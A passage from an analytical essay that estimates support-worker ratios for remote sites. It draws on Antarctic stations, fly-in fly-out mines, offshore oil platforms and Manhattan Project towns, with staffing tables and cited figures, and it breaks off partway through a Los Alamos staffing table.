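Removing McGrath's entire logistics category gives a rough lower figure of 5,700 to 6,700 for the workforce, since life support and headquarters alone came to between 0.9 and 1.2 people per combat soldier in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. This figure leaves out the mechanics, medics and storekeepers that McGrath counts under logistics, whom a power station still needs, but includes intelligence units, for which it has little use. Even the 12,000 figure covers only working adults, who would depend on other people to produce their food, fuel and spare parts.

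## Housing, heat and supply at Antarctic research stations

An Antarctic station is more like a remote power plant than an army is, because it stays in one place and is not under attack. Its staff still have to generate their own electricity, make fresh water, and ship in nearly all their food and all their fuel. The United States runs three stations all year. The largest, McMurdo, has 1,000 to 1,100 people in summer, a season of about 21 weeks, and about 180 in winter, according to an overview that the U.S. Antarctic Program prepared for its 2012 review. The South Pole station has about 250 people in summer, and Palmer, on the Antarctic Peninsula, has 40 to 45.

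### Nine days of support for each day of research

In its review, the U.S. Antarctic Program Blue Ribbon Panel found that support took nine person-days in Antarctica for every person-day of research from 2002 to 2011. The panel counted days worked by the contractor that operates and maintains the stations as support, and days spent by government-funded researchers as research. If the researchers are the core workers, the support ratio is 9. This is three times the highest ratio in McGrath's study of army deployments and the same as in the earlier example of a camp of 30,000 people, 3,000 of them technicians.

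The count excludes the military personnel who fly and service many of the aircraft, because they are neither contractor staff nor grantees. It also excludes people who work for the program in the United States, New Zealand or Chile, because it covers only days spent in Antarctica. It does include some work that is close to research, since the contractor runs the laboratories. The count stops in 2011, so it isn't a current figure.

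The ratio also depends on the time of year. In an average summer, contractor staff made up 68 percent of McMurdo's population, grantees (the researchers) and military personnel about 11 percent each, and other people the remaining 10 percent. That is about six contractor staff per researcher, or about eight support workers per researcher if everyone else counts as support.

The ratio was even lower on a busy day. On 13 January 2012, McMurdo's population was about 1,000, and another 211 researchers were at 26 field camps. Helicopters from McMurdo could reach 57 of them, 136 needed airplane support, and 18 relied on tractor convoys. If 11 percent of the people at McMurdo were researchers that day, about 320 researchers depended on about 890 other people, or 2.8 per researcher. This doesn't count any cooks and mechanics at the camps.

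The annual figure of 9 is higher than the busy-day figure of 2.8 partly because it includes a whole year of upkeep but only a few months of intensive research. Support staff arrive before most researchers to open McMurdo, and a crew maintains it through the winter, when few researchers are there. A power plant's technicians work all year, so the busy-day figure may be a better guide to how many support workers they would need.

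Logistics cost about four times as much as science, based on the panel's calculation that a 10 percent rise in logistics costs would consume 40 percent of the science budget. This ratio differs from the one based on days in Antarctica, perhaps partly because grants also pay for work that researchers do at their universities.

### What the support staff do

The table combines figures from the panel and the U.S. Antarctic Program's overview to show what the staff at McMurdo look after.

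| Function | Scale at McMurdo, about 2011 |
| --- | --- |
| Power and water | About 1.7 MW of electricity; fresh water made by reverse osmosis |
| Fuel | 6 million gallons delivered a year, some of it for the South Pole and inland camps |
| Vehicles and roads | More than 550 vehicles and other machines; over 100 miles of dirt and snow roads |
| Aircraft | Three airfields and a helicopter pad; about 400 flights a season by ski-equipped LC-130 cargo planes |
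| Cargo | 11.2 million pounds in and 9.3 million pounds out in a year |
| Kitchens | 21,000 meals a week in summer |
| Fire service | More than 70 career firefighters |

The six million gallons of fuel weigh about 40 million pounds, more than three times as much as all the other cargo. By comparison, fuel was about half of a heavy army brigade's supplies. Three wind turbines shared with New Zealand's neighboring base provide 20 to 30 percent of McMurdo's electricity, but they save only 118,000 gallons of fuel a year, about 2 percent of the delivery. Much of the remaining fuel goes to heating, vehicles and aircraft.

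The panel's figures for fuel and population at the South Pole work out to about 12 gallons per person per day, including power for the telescopes. Buying a gallon and getting it to the Pole cost $27.50 on average, but using one gallon less would have saved only the purchase price, about $3.50, because the tanker and the icebreaker have to make the trip anyway. Like the station doctor, they are a fixed minimum, and the program saves on them only when it cuts its fuel use enough to hire a smaller ship.

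Old equipment accounts for some of the labor. McMurdo had vehicles from the 1950s, and machinists made spare parts for them by hand because the parts were no longer sold. Staff bought parts for communications equipment on eBay. They kept supplies in 22 buildings and outdoors, and sometimes spent hours looking for an item under the snow. In one warehouse, forklifts fell through the floor. The panel blamed these conditions mainly on the lack of a budget for replacing buildings and equipment.

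It judged that the program could cut contractor staff by about 20 percent. That estimate relied mostly on its members' experience, and it said a detailed analysis should come first. The Antarctic Sun (2012), the program's newspaper, reported that the proposed cut covered logistics staff in Antarctica and elsewhere. If the contractor made the full cut in Antarctica and research stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 9 to 7.2. Even reviewers looking for savings thought most of the support was necessary, at least for a research program run in roughly the same way.

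The fire service has the clearest headcount of the support functions. McMurdo had about one career firefighter for every 15 people in summer, compared with roughly one for every 900 people in the United States. Its firefighters covered the airfields as well as the buildings, and dry air and strong winds make fires hard to control. While the panel was traveling to Palmer, a fire destroyed a Brazilian station and killed two people. Yet the South Pole and Palmer stations relied on volunteer fire brigades, which save posts but require members to stop their other work to train and fight fires.

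Housing affects how much work the staff can do. Some McMurdo rooms built for two housed five people, and in the 2007–2008 season at least a sixth of the station caught influenza, which takes up the time of healthy workers as well as sick ones. Extra beds also use fuel. The South Pole's overflow summer camp, which housed about 100 people, burned 13,000 gallons of fuel a year, which cost $46,000 to buy and about $350,000 including delivery.

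Waste takes labor because international rules require the program to remove it from Antarctica. Staff at McMurdo sort and pack it for shipment to the United States, including about 350,000 pounds of scrap wood a year. A mine or power station elsewhere could burn or bury much of this waste. Poor communications also add to the population. The South Pole's fast satellite links worked for only a few hours a day, which encouraged researchers to travel there when they might have run their instruments from home. Each visitor needed a bed, meals and a seat on a plane.

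### The supply chain outside Antarctica

Most supplies for the US stations start at Port Hueneme, a naval base in California. Staff there receive over 1,800 items a month and repack most of them, because ordinary packaging can't survive the trip across the tropics and into the cold. Once a year a chartered ship carries 500 to 600 containers to McMurdo by way of New Zealand, and a tanker brings the fuel. Before either can dock, an icebreaker has to open a channel through roughly ten miles of sea ice. The United States had no heavy icebreaker in service in 2012, so it had been hiring Russian and Swedish ships. If the cargo ship couldn't get through, aircraft could carry most of its load at four to ten times the cost per pound.

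People and urgent cargo fly to McMurdo from Christchurch, New Zealand, about 2,400 miles away. The program stores cold-weather clothing in Christchurch, and mechanics maintain the aircraft there. A ship from Punta Arenas, Chile, supplies Palmer about every six weeks. In its response to the panel, the National Science Foundation, which manages the program, lists Christchurch and Punta Arenas among the logistics centers that panel members visited, along with the contractor's headquarters in Centennial, Colorado, and the 109th Airlift Wing of the New York Air National Guard in Schenectady, which flies the LC-130s.

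Some of this labor can be estimated. The foundation paid for about 220 full-time staff at the Air National Guard. If each worked 230 days a year, they worked about 50,000 days in total, though some of those days went to flights in the Arctic and some were spent in Antarctica. The contractor had about 1,000 workers in Antarctica, of whom about 30 percent, or 300, were permanent. Since well over half of all its full-time staff spent at least part of the summer there, up to 300 others stayed away all year. At 230 days each, they worked up to 69,000 days.

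Together, the two groups could account for about 120,000 days a year, compared with the roughly 105,000 days that contractor staff spent at McMurdo in a summer. The 120,000-day estimate is generous, but it suggests that counting the program's own offices and air bases would add many support workers. It still leaves out the ship crews, the refinery workers who make the fuel and the farmers who grow the food.

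Hiring also takes a lot of off-site work. Besides the medical screening, the contractor runs background checks every year and gives psychological examinations to people who will stay through the winter. Up to half of those who sign up for the winter drop out, some as late as the last flight from the South Pole, and the contractor has to screen and train replacements.

### Winter crews and an empty station

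The South Pole station is cut off for about eight and a half months, so its winter crew has to run it without visitors. The panel puts the crew at about 50, and the U.S. Antarctic Program puts it at 65. Each telescope or other experiment typically has one or two people who stay for the winter. If that makes ten researchers, there are 4 to 5.5 support workers per researcher. This rough estimate is well below 9, probably because much of the summer work, such as unloading planes and running overflow housing, stops.

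Neumayer, the German station that hosted the EDEN ISS greenhouse, has an even smaller winter staff. Its usual nine-person crew consists of four scientists, a doctor, a cook, an engineer, an electrician and a technician who runs the computers and radio. That is 1.25 support workers per scientist. The crew shares the chores. This ratio excludes the larger summer staff, who handle most of the deliveries and construction.

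Halley, a British station on a floating ice shelf, shows that some core work can continue with no people on site. The British Antarctic Survey has withdrawn its staff each winter since 2017, because cracks in the ice made it unsafe to leave a crew where aircraft could not easily reach them. In 2019 a small gas turbine powered weather, ozone and space-weather instruments through the winter, so the empty station needed neither a mechanic nor a cook.

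The arrangement still needed engineers to install the turbine and fill its fuel tanks in the summer, and a crew to return and service it. If an instrument had failed in May, it would have stayed broken until the crew came back. Scientists can accept a gap in their ozone readings, but an operator that had to supply uninterrupted power would need a second turbine or someone nearby who could repair the first.

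Automating part of a job also reduces the support it needs. A tractor convoy from McMurdo to the South Pole took a crew of ten and about 45 days for the round trip, and carried about 780,000 pounds, the load of 30 LC-130 flights. The panel proposed having unmanned tractors follow a lead vehicle, which would let a smaller crew drive for up to 20 hours a day instead of 12. Fewer drivers would need less food and fewer beds on the way. But the mechanics would probably have more work, because each tractor would run longer.

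### Counting the power-plant mechanic as a core worker

At a research station, the mechanic who keeps the generators running is a support worker, because the station exists for research. If the station existed to produce power, the same mechanic would be a core worker, and there would be no researchers to count. The ratio of 9 therefore can't be applied directly to a power plant or a data center.

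Neumayer's crew is small enough to reclassify person by person. Excluding the four scientists and counting the engineer, electrician and computer technician as core workers leaves the doctor and cook as the only support workers. This lowers the ratio from 1.25 support workers per core worker to 0.67, although the five remaining people do the same jobs.

The split at McMurdo is harder to estimate because the table gives a headcount for only one trade, firefighting. Power-plant operators, electricians, pipefitters, machinists, vehicle mechanics and communications technicians, among others, would become core workers. Cooks, cleaners, clinic staff, storekeepers, firefighters and administrators would still be support workers. Firefighters were about a tenth of the contractor's summer staff, and kitchens, housing and cargo also took many people, so the technical trades probably made up no more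 than half.

The next table assumes they made up 25, 35 or 50 percent of contractor staff. It uses McMurdo's average summer population, excluding researchers. The last column also counts military personnel and everyone else at the station as support.

| Contractor staff in technical trades (percent) | Support ratio, contractor staff only | Support ratio, everyone except researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
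| 25 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 35 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The re-sorted ratio of support workers to technicians is between 1 and about 4, with a middle estimate of 2 to 3. Across the full range, 3,000 technicians would mean a total workforce of 6,000 to 16,000, compared with 7,700 to 12,000 using the army ratios. Both workforce ranges count only working adults and assume that deliveries continue.

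This estimate has known errors in opposite directions. The table counts every mechanic as a core worker, but some mechanics heat dormitories or repair the trucks that deliver food. At a power plant that work would count as support, so the true ratio of support to core workers would be higher. But much of McMurdo's support serves research, which a power plant wouldn't need. Without researchers, the station would need no laboratory staff or field camps and fewer helicopters and LC-130 flights, and so fewer cooks and storekeepers for the people who provide them. A power plant on a road, with no ice runways to maintain, would need even fewer support workers.

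## Shift rotation and turnover at mining camps and offshore platforms

Staff at an Antarctic station stay for a season or a year, but many remote mines and most offshore oil platforms change their crews every few weeks. The mining industry calls this fly-in fly-out (FIFO). Workers fly to the site, live in a camp for one to four weeks, work 12-hour shifts every day and then fly home for their time off. Their families stay in an ordinary town that already has schools, shops and hospitals, so the camp needs none of these. Since the 1970s mining companies have mostly built camps instead of new towns, partly because towns cost so much to build and run. A camp has fewer residents than a town would, but the company needs more employees to cover each job while its usual holder is at home.

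### The rotation factor

A control room that must always have one operator on duty needs 168 hours of work a week. On 12-hour shifts, two operators live on site and split the day, each working 84 hours a week. If operators spend as much time at home as on site, another two are at home, so the post takes four people, who average 42 hours a week over the year. The number of people on the payroll for each post is the *rotation factor*:

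R = (24/h) × (on + off)/on × 1/(1 − s).

Here h is the shift length in hours, "on" and "off" are the days on site and at home, and s is the share of rostered time that people miss through leave, training and sickness. If s is 0.1, the factor of four becomes 4.4. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that offshore employers could count annual leave as part of the weeks at home, so leave need not add to s for UK offshore workers. The table uses 12-hour shifts and an s of zero.

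| Roster | People per round-the-clock post | Average hours a week | Round trips a year per post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days on, 7 off | 3 | 56 | 52 |
| 9 days on, 5 off | 3.1 | 54 | 81 |
| 8 days on, 6 off | 3.5 | 48 | 91 |
| 14 days on, 14 off | 4 | 42 | 52 |
| 14 days on, 21 off | 5 | 34 | 52 |
| 14 days on, 28 off | 6 | 28 | 52 |

Beach, Brereton and Cliff (2003), in *Workforce Turnover in FIFO Mining Operations in Australia*, cite a 1997 survey in which 11 of 14 fly-in mines worked 14 days on and 7 off. Miners who flew out of Cairns, in Queensland, mostly worked 7 days on and 7 off or 8 on and 6 off, according to James Cook University's *FIFO workforce in Cairns*. Offshore crews tend to get more time at home. Orion Jobs' *Operations Technician* (2026) advertises two weeks on and three off on a fixed North Sea platform, and NES Fircroft's *Offshore Ops Technician* advertises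 two on and two off. Apprentice cooks at Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, work two weeks and then have four off.

The number of trips depends only on the length of the stint, not on the time off between stints. Eight-day stints require 75 percent more flights than two-week stints, so they need more pilots and aircraft mechanics.

A figure such as 3,000 technicians is ambiguous at a rotating site. If it counts people on the payroll with equal time on and off, 1,500 of them are on site at any moment, filling 750 round-the-clock posts. If it counts round-the-clock posts, the payroll is 12,000. Support workers rotate too. If they work the same roster as the technicians, a camp that needs one support worker for each technician on site also needs one for each technician at home, so rotation raises both headcounts without changing the support ratio.

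### The crew of an offshore platform

ExxonMobil Canada Properties' *Socio-economic Impact Statement and Sustainable Development Report* (2011) forecast that the planned Hebron oil platform, 340 km off Newfoundland, would have about 230 offshore positions and need about 460 people to fill them. Each position is one person on board and takes two people, so a round-the-clock post, which is two positions, takes four. The forecast appears to allow nothing for sickness or training. If workers missed a tenth of their rostered time, the same positions would take 511 people.

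The company also expected to need tanker crews and onshore staff, and estimated their numbers from three existing projects in the area.

| Hebron forecast, 2011 | People |
| --- | --- |
| On the platform at one time | 230 |
| Offshore crew on the payroll | 460 |
| Tanker crew | 72 to 150 |
| Onshore and support workers | 479 to 531 |
| Total payroll | 1,011 to 1,141 |

The forecast works out to 4.4 to 5 people on the payroll for each person on the platform, and more than half of those on the payroll never live there. Hebron Project's *Hebron Canada-Newfoundland & Labrador Benefits Report* (2026) counts 1,121 full-time equivalents in the first quarter of 2026, which is close to the forecast, although the count may not cover exactly the same groups.

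Hibernia Management and Development Company's *Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Benefits Report* (2026) breaks down the neighboring Hibernia platform's workforce by occupation. It gives 689 full-time equivalents offshore and 467 onshore for April to June 2026.

| Occupation at Hibernia, offshore and onshore | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Skilled crafts and trades | 366 |
| Technicians | 181 |
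| Manual workers | 147 |
| Supervisors and managers | 133 |
| Professionals other than engineers | 115 |
| Engineers | 90 |
| Administrative and clerical | 72 |
| Students | 35 |
| Sales and service | 14 |

If the craft workers, technicians and engineers are the core workers, there are 637 of them and about 0.8 other workers for each. This ratio is below the range of 1 to 4 estimated for McMurdo and is probably too low. Canadian statistics normally put cooks and cleaners under sales and service, but the 14 people in that category, working on rotation, could not feed and clean for a crew of several hundred, so most of the caterers must be under another heading or outside the count. The table also has no separate line for medics or helicopter and supply-boat crews.

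The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Catering personnel on operator contracts* records that in 1985 Statoil (now Equinor) advertised 68 catering jobs on one platform, Gullfaks A. If caterers spent a third to a half of their time on board, 23 to 34 of them would have been there at once. For 300 residents, that would be 0.08 to 0.11 caterers per person, close to the figure for the Neumayer station. Offshore caterers usually also clean the cabins and do the laundry.

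Helicopters and boats bring in everything the platform uses. If Hebron's 230 people changed over every two weeks, they would fill about six flights a week in a 19-seat helicopter. A search-and-rescue crew must also be available, and several operators share one. In October 2020 the rescue helicopter left to answer a civilian emergency, and the platforms had no search-and-rescue cover for about nine hours, according to an incident log from the regulator, C-NLOPB. Medical evacuation flights remained available. Sharing the crew spreads its fixed minimum staff over several platforms, while a lone platform would have to keep its own crew.

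A much smaller team ran DP2, a platform on the Frigg gas field in the North Sea. The *Frigg Competence Requirement Manual for Offshore Personnel* (2002) lists six positions for it: a manager, a safety and production operator, a night production operator, a mechanic, an instrument technician and an electrician. Filling these positions takes 12 people if they spend equal time on and off, or 15 if they work two weeks on and three off. The manual lists helideck duty and control-room relief as extra qualifications rather than positions, which suggests that people with other jobs covered them. Its list of positions for the field has no cook, so the caterers were probably contractors.

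Permanent crews also rely on visitors. OEUK's *Workforce Insight 2025*, published by the British offshore industry's trade body, counts 40,023 people who traveled offshore in 2024, of whom 22,342 spent more than 100 nights there. The other 17,681 came for shorter jobs. If regulars averaged 150 nights and visitors 30, visitors made up 44 percent of the people but only 14 percent of the nights. A site cut off from outside workers would have to keep some of those specialists all year for a few weeks of work each. The headcount is uncertain, since OEUK's online *Workforce map* gives 46,070 people for 2024.

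Many workers on UK platforms are there to stop the structure from deteriorating. A 2024 census by the Engineering Construction Industry Training Board (summarized in Offshore Engineer's *ECITB*) found that scaffolders, riggers, blasters and painters were among the most common occupations in the part of the offshore workforce it covered. A power station on land would need fewer people in these trades, because salt water doesn't corrode it as quickly.

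Mine staffing is harder to break down by job because contractors do so much of the work. At some of the nine Australian mines that Beach and colleagues studied, contractors employed most of the people on site and handled entire functions, including the mining itself. The mining companies generally kept no records of turnover among contractors' staff. A company's own headcount at such a mine can leave out kitchen staff, cleaners and many of the pit workers.

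### Turnover and replacements

Beach and colleagues collected 2002 turnover rates from seven mines that were wholly or partly fly-in fly-out (FIFO) and two whose workers lived in a nearby town. They defined turnover as the number of vacancies created by departures in a year, excluding redundancies, as a share of the company's own employees. Turnover at the FIFO mines ranged from 10 to 28 percent and averaged 21 percent. The two town-based mines had rates of 8 and 27 percent, and the sample is too small to show that FIFO raises turnover.

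Larger surveys do show higher turnover with long-distance commuting. In a 2001 survey of Australian mining professionals, which Beach and colleagues also cite, 17.5 percent of long-distance commuters had changed jobs in the past year, compared with 10.9 percent of those with town-based jobs. Among 4,700 workers surveyed in Western Australia, length of service was shortest in gold and nickel, the sectors with the most fly-in fly-out mines, and longest in coal and alumina, whose workers live locally. Pay and working conditions also differ between those sectors, so rotation may not explain all of the gap.

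Later estimates are higher. Researchers at Edith Cowan University put annual turnover among Western Australia's 50,000 FIFO workers at 25 percent, according to International Business Times' *Study Estimates 25% Annual Turnover Rate for FIFO Workers*. Business News Australia's *REPORT SHOWS MINERS LOSE MORE THAN HALF THEIR FIFO STAFF* reported 61.5 percent for non-resident employees in Queensland, twice the rate for any other type. The Queensland figure comes from a skills consultancy and may reflect a boom, when workers could easily find better offers.

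The next table applies these rates to a workforce of 3,000.

| Source of the rate | Annual turnover (percent) | Replacements a year for 3,000 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Town-based mine with the lower rate, 2002 | 8 | 240 |
| FIFO mine with the lowest rate, 2002 | 10 | 300 |
| Average of seven FIFO mines, 2002 | 21 | 630 |
| Western Australian FIFO estimate | 25 | 750 |
| Town-based mine with the higher rate, 2002 | 27 | 810 |
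| FIFO mine with the highest rate, 2002 | 28 | 840 |
| Queensland non-resident employees | 61.5 | 1,845 |

At 21 percent annual turnover, the company recruits 6,300 people in ten years to keep 3,000 jobs filled. If each recruit trains for three months, about 160 people, or 5 percent of the workforce, are in training at any time. Counting them as absent raises a rotation factor of 4 to about 4.2. The company also needs instructors, recruiters, and replacements for cooks and cleaners who leave.

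Beach and colleagues used methods from other industries to estimate that turnover at the average rate of 21 percent cost an open-cut mine with 300 employees about A$2.8 million a year, or roughly A$44,000 per departure. None of the mines tracked this cost.

Most people who quit a mine take a job at another mine, and the first mine hires someone who has left a third. A site with no outside labor market couldn't recruit that way. Its workers would also have no other employer to move to, so it might have lower turnover but more people who want to leave.

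### Distress, fatigue and what employers add

A study for the Western Australian government found high psychological distress in 33 percent of fly-in fly-out (FIFO) workers and 17 percent of other workers. It surveyed more than 4,000 current and former FIFO workers and partners, according to Centre for Transformative Work Design's *CTWD's new FIFO research report found much can be done* (2018). FIFO workers also had more burnout and experienced more bullying, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Report calls for action to improve mental health and wellbeing*. A third of their partners also had high or very high distress, according to SBS's *High mental distress among FIFO workers*. At the study's rates, a FIFO workforce of 3,000 would have 480 more people with high distress than a non-FIFO workforce of the same size.

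Surveys of remote miners can't easily separate the effects of rotation from those of mining, or from the kinds of people who take such jobs. *Correlates of psychological distress among workers in the mining industry* found moderate to very high distress in 44.4 percent of 1,799 workers at four remote Australian mines, compared with 27.2 percent of the general population. But *A Narrative Review of Health Status and Healthcare Delivery* cites a rate of 39 percent among coal miners as an example of poor mental health in resource workers who are not fly-in fly-out (FIFO). Much of the gap may therefore come from mining. In *The mental health of fly-in fly-out workers before and during COVID-19*, Gilbert, Fruhen and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison, using a matched sample of other workers. FIFO workers still had worse mental health before the pandemic and higher distress during it.

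Long shifts probably contribute to turnover. At the four remote mines, people who worked shifts of more than 12 hours were more likely to be distressed. Night workers also have to sleep during the day. *Managing a FIFO workforce* lists daytime noise near their rooms as a common complaint, along with poor food, poor cleaning and too little recreation. Eight-hour shifts would give people more time to recover, but each round-the-clock post would need three people on site, and six on the payroll with equal time on and off.

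Employers use high pay, better food, gyms and shorter stints to keep workers. High pay requires no extra staff on site. Fly-in fly-out miners living in Cairns earned far more than local wages. Better food and cleaning require more cooks and cleaners. In a camp of 3,000, adding one recreation or kitchen worker per 100 residents would mean 30 more people on site and 60 more on the payroll.

Shorter stints require more workers. Beach and colleagues found that mines with rosters of nine days on and five off, or eight on and six off, generally had lower turnover. A company with 3,000 technicians working 14 days on and 7 off can fill 1,000 round-the-clock posts, but it would need 3,500 technicians on the eight-and-six roster. If turnover fell from 21 to 12 percent, the company would recruit 420 people a year instead of 630. It would add 500 permanent staff and many flights to avoid 210 hires a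 year. The roster isn't the only factor, since one mine in the study kept turnover at 12 percent with 14 days on and 7 off. The researchers also credit training and a good workplace culture.

### Unattended platforms and remote control rooms

Some platforms, like the Halley station in winter, operate with nobody on board. Oseberg H, a small Norwegian platform that started up in 2018, has no living quarters or helideck. Operators control it from the main Oseberg field center, and its designers planned for only one or two maintenance visits a year. Norway's Ekofisk field already used remote control before its conversion in the late 1990s. Technicians in one control room tracked the outlying installations, whose data their computers collected every other minute, and could shut one down with a single button, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Operations and well workovers*.

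Moving a control room to a city saves the site beds, meals and flights, but the room still needs operators. A post staffed 168 hours a week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, about the same as on an equal-time roster offshore.

The mining company Rio Tinto runs much of its iron ore network in Western Australia from an operations center in Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines, with roughly 400 staff. If all 400 would otherwise have worked on site with equal time on and off, they would have filled 200 beds. At 0.08 to 0.11 caterers per resident, they would have needed 16 to 22 caterers on site, or 32 to 44 on the payroll. On these assumptions, moving the 400 jobs to Perth eliminated about 40 catering jobs at the camps. Restaurants and shops in Perth now supply the staff's food, but this estimate doesn't count their workers because they are outside the camps.

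Automation removes some jobs outright. Mining Technology reports that many fly-in, fly-out mines in Australia now use automated fleets or robotic drills instead of drivers and operators, and that support work such as flight logistics is becoming computerised. There is no sign of jobs moving ashore at Hibernia. Hibernia Management and Development Company's *Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Benefits Report* for 2023 gives 724 full-time equivalents offshore and 556 onshore at the end of the year. By mid-2026 the offshore figure had fallen by 5 percent and the onshore figure by 16 percent, although planned maintenance in 2026 may have raised the offshore number.

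Unattended platforms still need repairs. The NES Fircroft advertisement is for a walk-to-work ("W2W") team, whose members usually live on a ship and cross to the platform by gangway. The ship has its own sailors, engineers and cooks, so some of the support work moves from the platform to the ship.

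## Families and town services in closed nuclear cities

A fly-in mining camp has no school because the miners' children live elsewhere. When workers live on site for years, they bring families or start them there, and the camp becomes a town with teachers, midwives, shopkeepers and police. After a few decades it also has pensioners. As a result, p (the share of residents who work) falls from 1 toward one half in the formula for people per core worker.

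A rough calculation shows why p, the share of residents with jobs, settles near 0.45. If people live to 75, work from 20 to 60 and spend their whole lives in the town, then 40 of every 75 residents in a stable population, or 53 percent, are of working age. If 85 percent of those people have jobs, p is about 0.45. In a new town p starts much higher, because the first residents are young adults and nobody has retired yet.

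The towns of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, show the early part of this change. Workers in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, and Richland, Washington, housed the staff of the Hanford plutonium plants. The government owned all three towns and decided who could live there. The Soviet Union began building closed nuclear cities in 1946, and those are old enough to have several generations of residents.

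### Planned and actual populations

The planners of all three American towns underestimated how many people would live in them.

| Town | First plan | Revised plan, 1943 or later | Population in 1945 | 1945 population divided by first plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | 13,000 | 42,000 | about 75,000 | 5.8 |
| Los Alamos | 300 | none given | about 8,200 | 27 |
| Richland | 6,500 | 17,500 | 15,401 | 2.4 |

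The peak figure for Oak Ridge comes from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013), published by Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the plants the project built there, quotes his memoir. According to Y-12, the first plan was for 3,000 houses, 14 dormitories and three apartment buildings. The Army began homes for another 5,000 families in the fall of 1943 and a third program of 1,300 more family units in early 1945, according to the Department of Energy.

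The first estimate for Los Alamos was based on a laboratory of 30 scientists, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. By December 1942 the Army was ordering living quarters for about 300 people, and construction crews alone soon brought the population to 1,500. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), written by an Army officer who served there, gives 5,675 residents at the end of 1944 and estimates of 8,200 for 1945 and 10,000 for 1946. These figures are approximate because the Army kept the total secret and did not attempt an official census until April 1946. The National Park Service puts the 1945 population at 6,000.

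Much of the growth came from the technical program, which kept expanding as the scientists and engineers learned what the work involved. Each addition to the technical staff required more cooks, drivers and guards, who also needed housing. Secrecy added more people, because Los Alamos employees' families could not live in Santa Fe or any other town within 40 miles, so the Army had to house them on site or leave them far away. According to the Los Alamos history, the Army also started a free bus service because it had too little housing for the laborers, mechanics and maids it needed. In October 1943, nine soldiers who could sleep at the fire station replaced civilian firefighters, who lived in apartments with their families.

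Richland's final population was below the number in its revised plan. The village mainly housed the plant's operating staff, whose numbers were probably easier to predict than a research laboratory's.

### Construction crews and operating staff

Employment at Oak Ridge peaked at 82,000 in May 1945, 7,000 more than the town's peak population, so many workers must have lived elsewhere. If 60 percent of residents had jobs there, 45,000 workers lived in the town and 37,000 commuted. By the end of 1946, employment had fallen by two-thirds, to 28,000, and population by less than half, to 42,000, or 1.5 residents per job. Groves's employment totals combine builders, plant operators and town staff, and the end of construction probably caused much of the decline in jobs.

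The Hanford project housed its builders and operators separately. According to the Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site*, scientists had advised that operating staff could not safely live within ten miles of the main plants. The Army and the DuPont company, which built and ran the plants, therefore put the operating village at Richland, about 25 miles away. The construction camp was at Hanford itself and held 50,000 people by the summer of 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That was more than three times Richland's peak population. The separation took time. Construction staff occupied 80 percent of Richland's housing until January 1944, and by March half of the housing was going to operating employees, 40 percent to construction staff and 10 percent to government staff.

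Richland is the better guide to how many people it takes to keep a plant running, but the Hanford construction camp is useful for showing what it takes to feed a large workforce. The camp had eight mess halls. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford Construction Camp*, a chemical engineer recalled hearing that the dining halls could feed 10,000 people at a sitting. Men who worked too far from a mess hall could buy a box lunch for 55 cents. According to the museum's *Life at Hanford*, about 370 people, mostly wives of construction workers, made 50,000 to 55,000 lunches a day, or about 140 each.

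The figure of 50,000 lunches a day is hard to reconcile with the total. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harry Petcher's Interview*, with the man who ran the box lunch department, puts the total at 3,088,480 lunches in twenty months, or about 5,100 a day. The larger daily figure may describe the busiest days, or one of the numbers may be wrong by a factor of ten. The labor per meal is therefore just as uncertain, since 370 workers would each have made about 14 lunches a day at the lower figure and 135 at the higher one.

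### Schools, births and the sick

In June 1944 Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, described the population of Los Alamos in a memo asking for a larger hospital. About a sixth of the residents were children, a third of whom were under two, and about a fifth of the married women were pregnant. About half of the residents were in the military. Even if every adult had a job, p, the share of residents who worked, would have been at most 0.83.

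The Army had equipped the Los Alamos hospital mainly for industrial accidents. It had 24 beds in space for 19, and five patients for its three maternity beds. According to the Science History Institute, 80 babies were born at Los Alamos in the first year and more than 200 by the end of the war. If the average population that first year was 3,000, the birth rate was about 27 per 1,000, more than twice the rate assumed earlier for an ordinary town. Groves wanted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, to stop the baby boom, but Oppenheimer declined. By the end of 1946 the hospital had 107 beds.

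Single people also added to the hospital's work. More than a third of the civilians were single, and Warren wrote that the hospital had to admit them even for mild illnesses because nobody could look after them in the dormitories. Married patients, especially wives, also stayed longer because families had no household help.

The school opened with nine teachers for 140 children. By the end of 1946 it had 31 teachers and a superintendent for just over 350 children, or about one teacher for every 11. This was generous staffing, but the teachers were only 0.3 percent of the population. A nursery school with eight staff looked after younger children so that their mothers could work.

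According to the Los Alamos history, nearly all dependents had jobs at first because the Army gave housing only to employees. As housing became available, the ratio of dependents rose and the share of workers fell, mainly because civilians with families replaced soldiers who had come alone.

### Guards and other town staff

Guards count as support workers because a closed site can't operate without them. The Army's first military police unit at Los Alamos had 196 men and seven officers. By the end of 1946 it had about 500 men to cover 44 full-time posts, or about 11 per post, compared with about four for a control room on an equal-time offshore roster. The posts took 115 men every 24 hours. Most of the rest were presumably off duty or doing other jobs, such as patrolling roads, escorting workmen and running the unit's own kitchen and supply room.

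The guards needed support too. They began with 134 horses for mounted patrols and some dogs, and the Army sent a veterinarian to care for the animals. The Army gave up the mounted posts as impractical in January 1944. An alarm on the laboratory fence saved no labor, because strong winds set it off and the Army removed it. A separate security office, which investigated new employees and protected secret documents, grew from two people in 1943 to 132 at the end of 1946.

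The number of firefighters grew from six in April 1943 to about 93, or one for every 108 residents. That is a far higher ratio than the one per 900 in the United States, but lower than McMurdo's one per 15. The buildings were wooden, and work at the test sites set the surrounding brush and forest on fire.

Enough of the staff can be counted to estimate a, the number of support workers per resident, for Los Alamos in 1946.

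| Group | People |
| --- | --- |
| Civil service staff who moved in April to the Zia Company, the contractor that took over town services | 1,800 |
| Remaining civil service staff, December | 419 |
| Military police, December | 500 |
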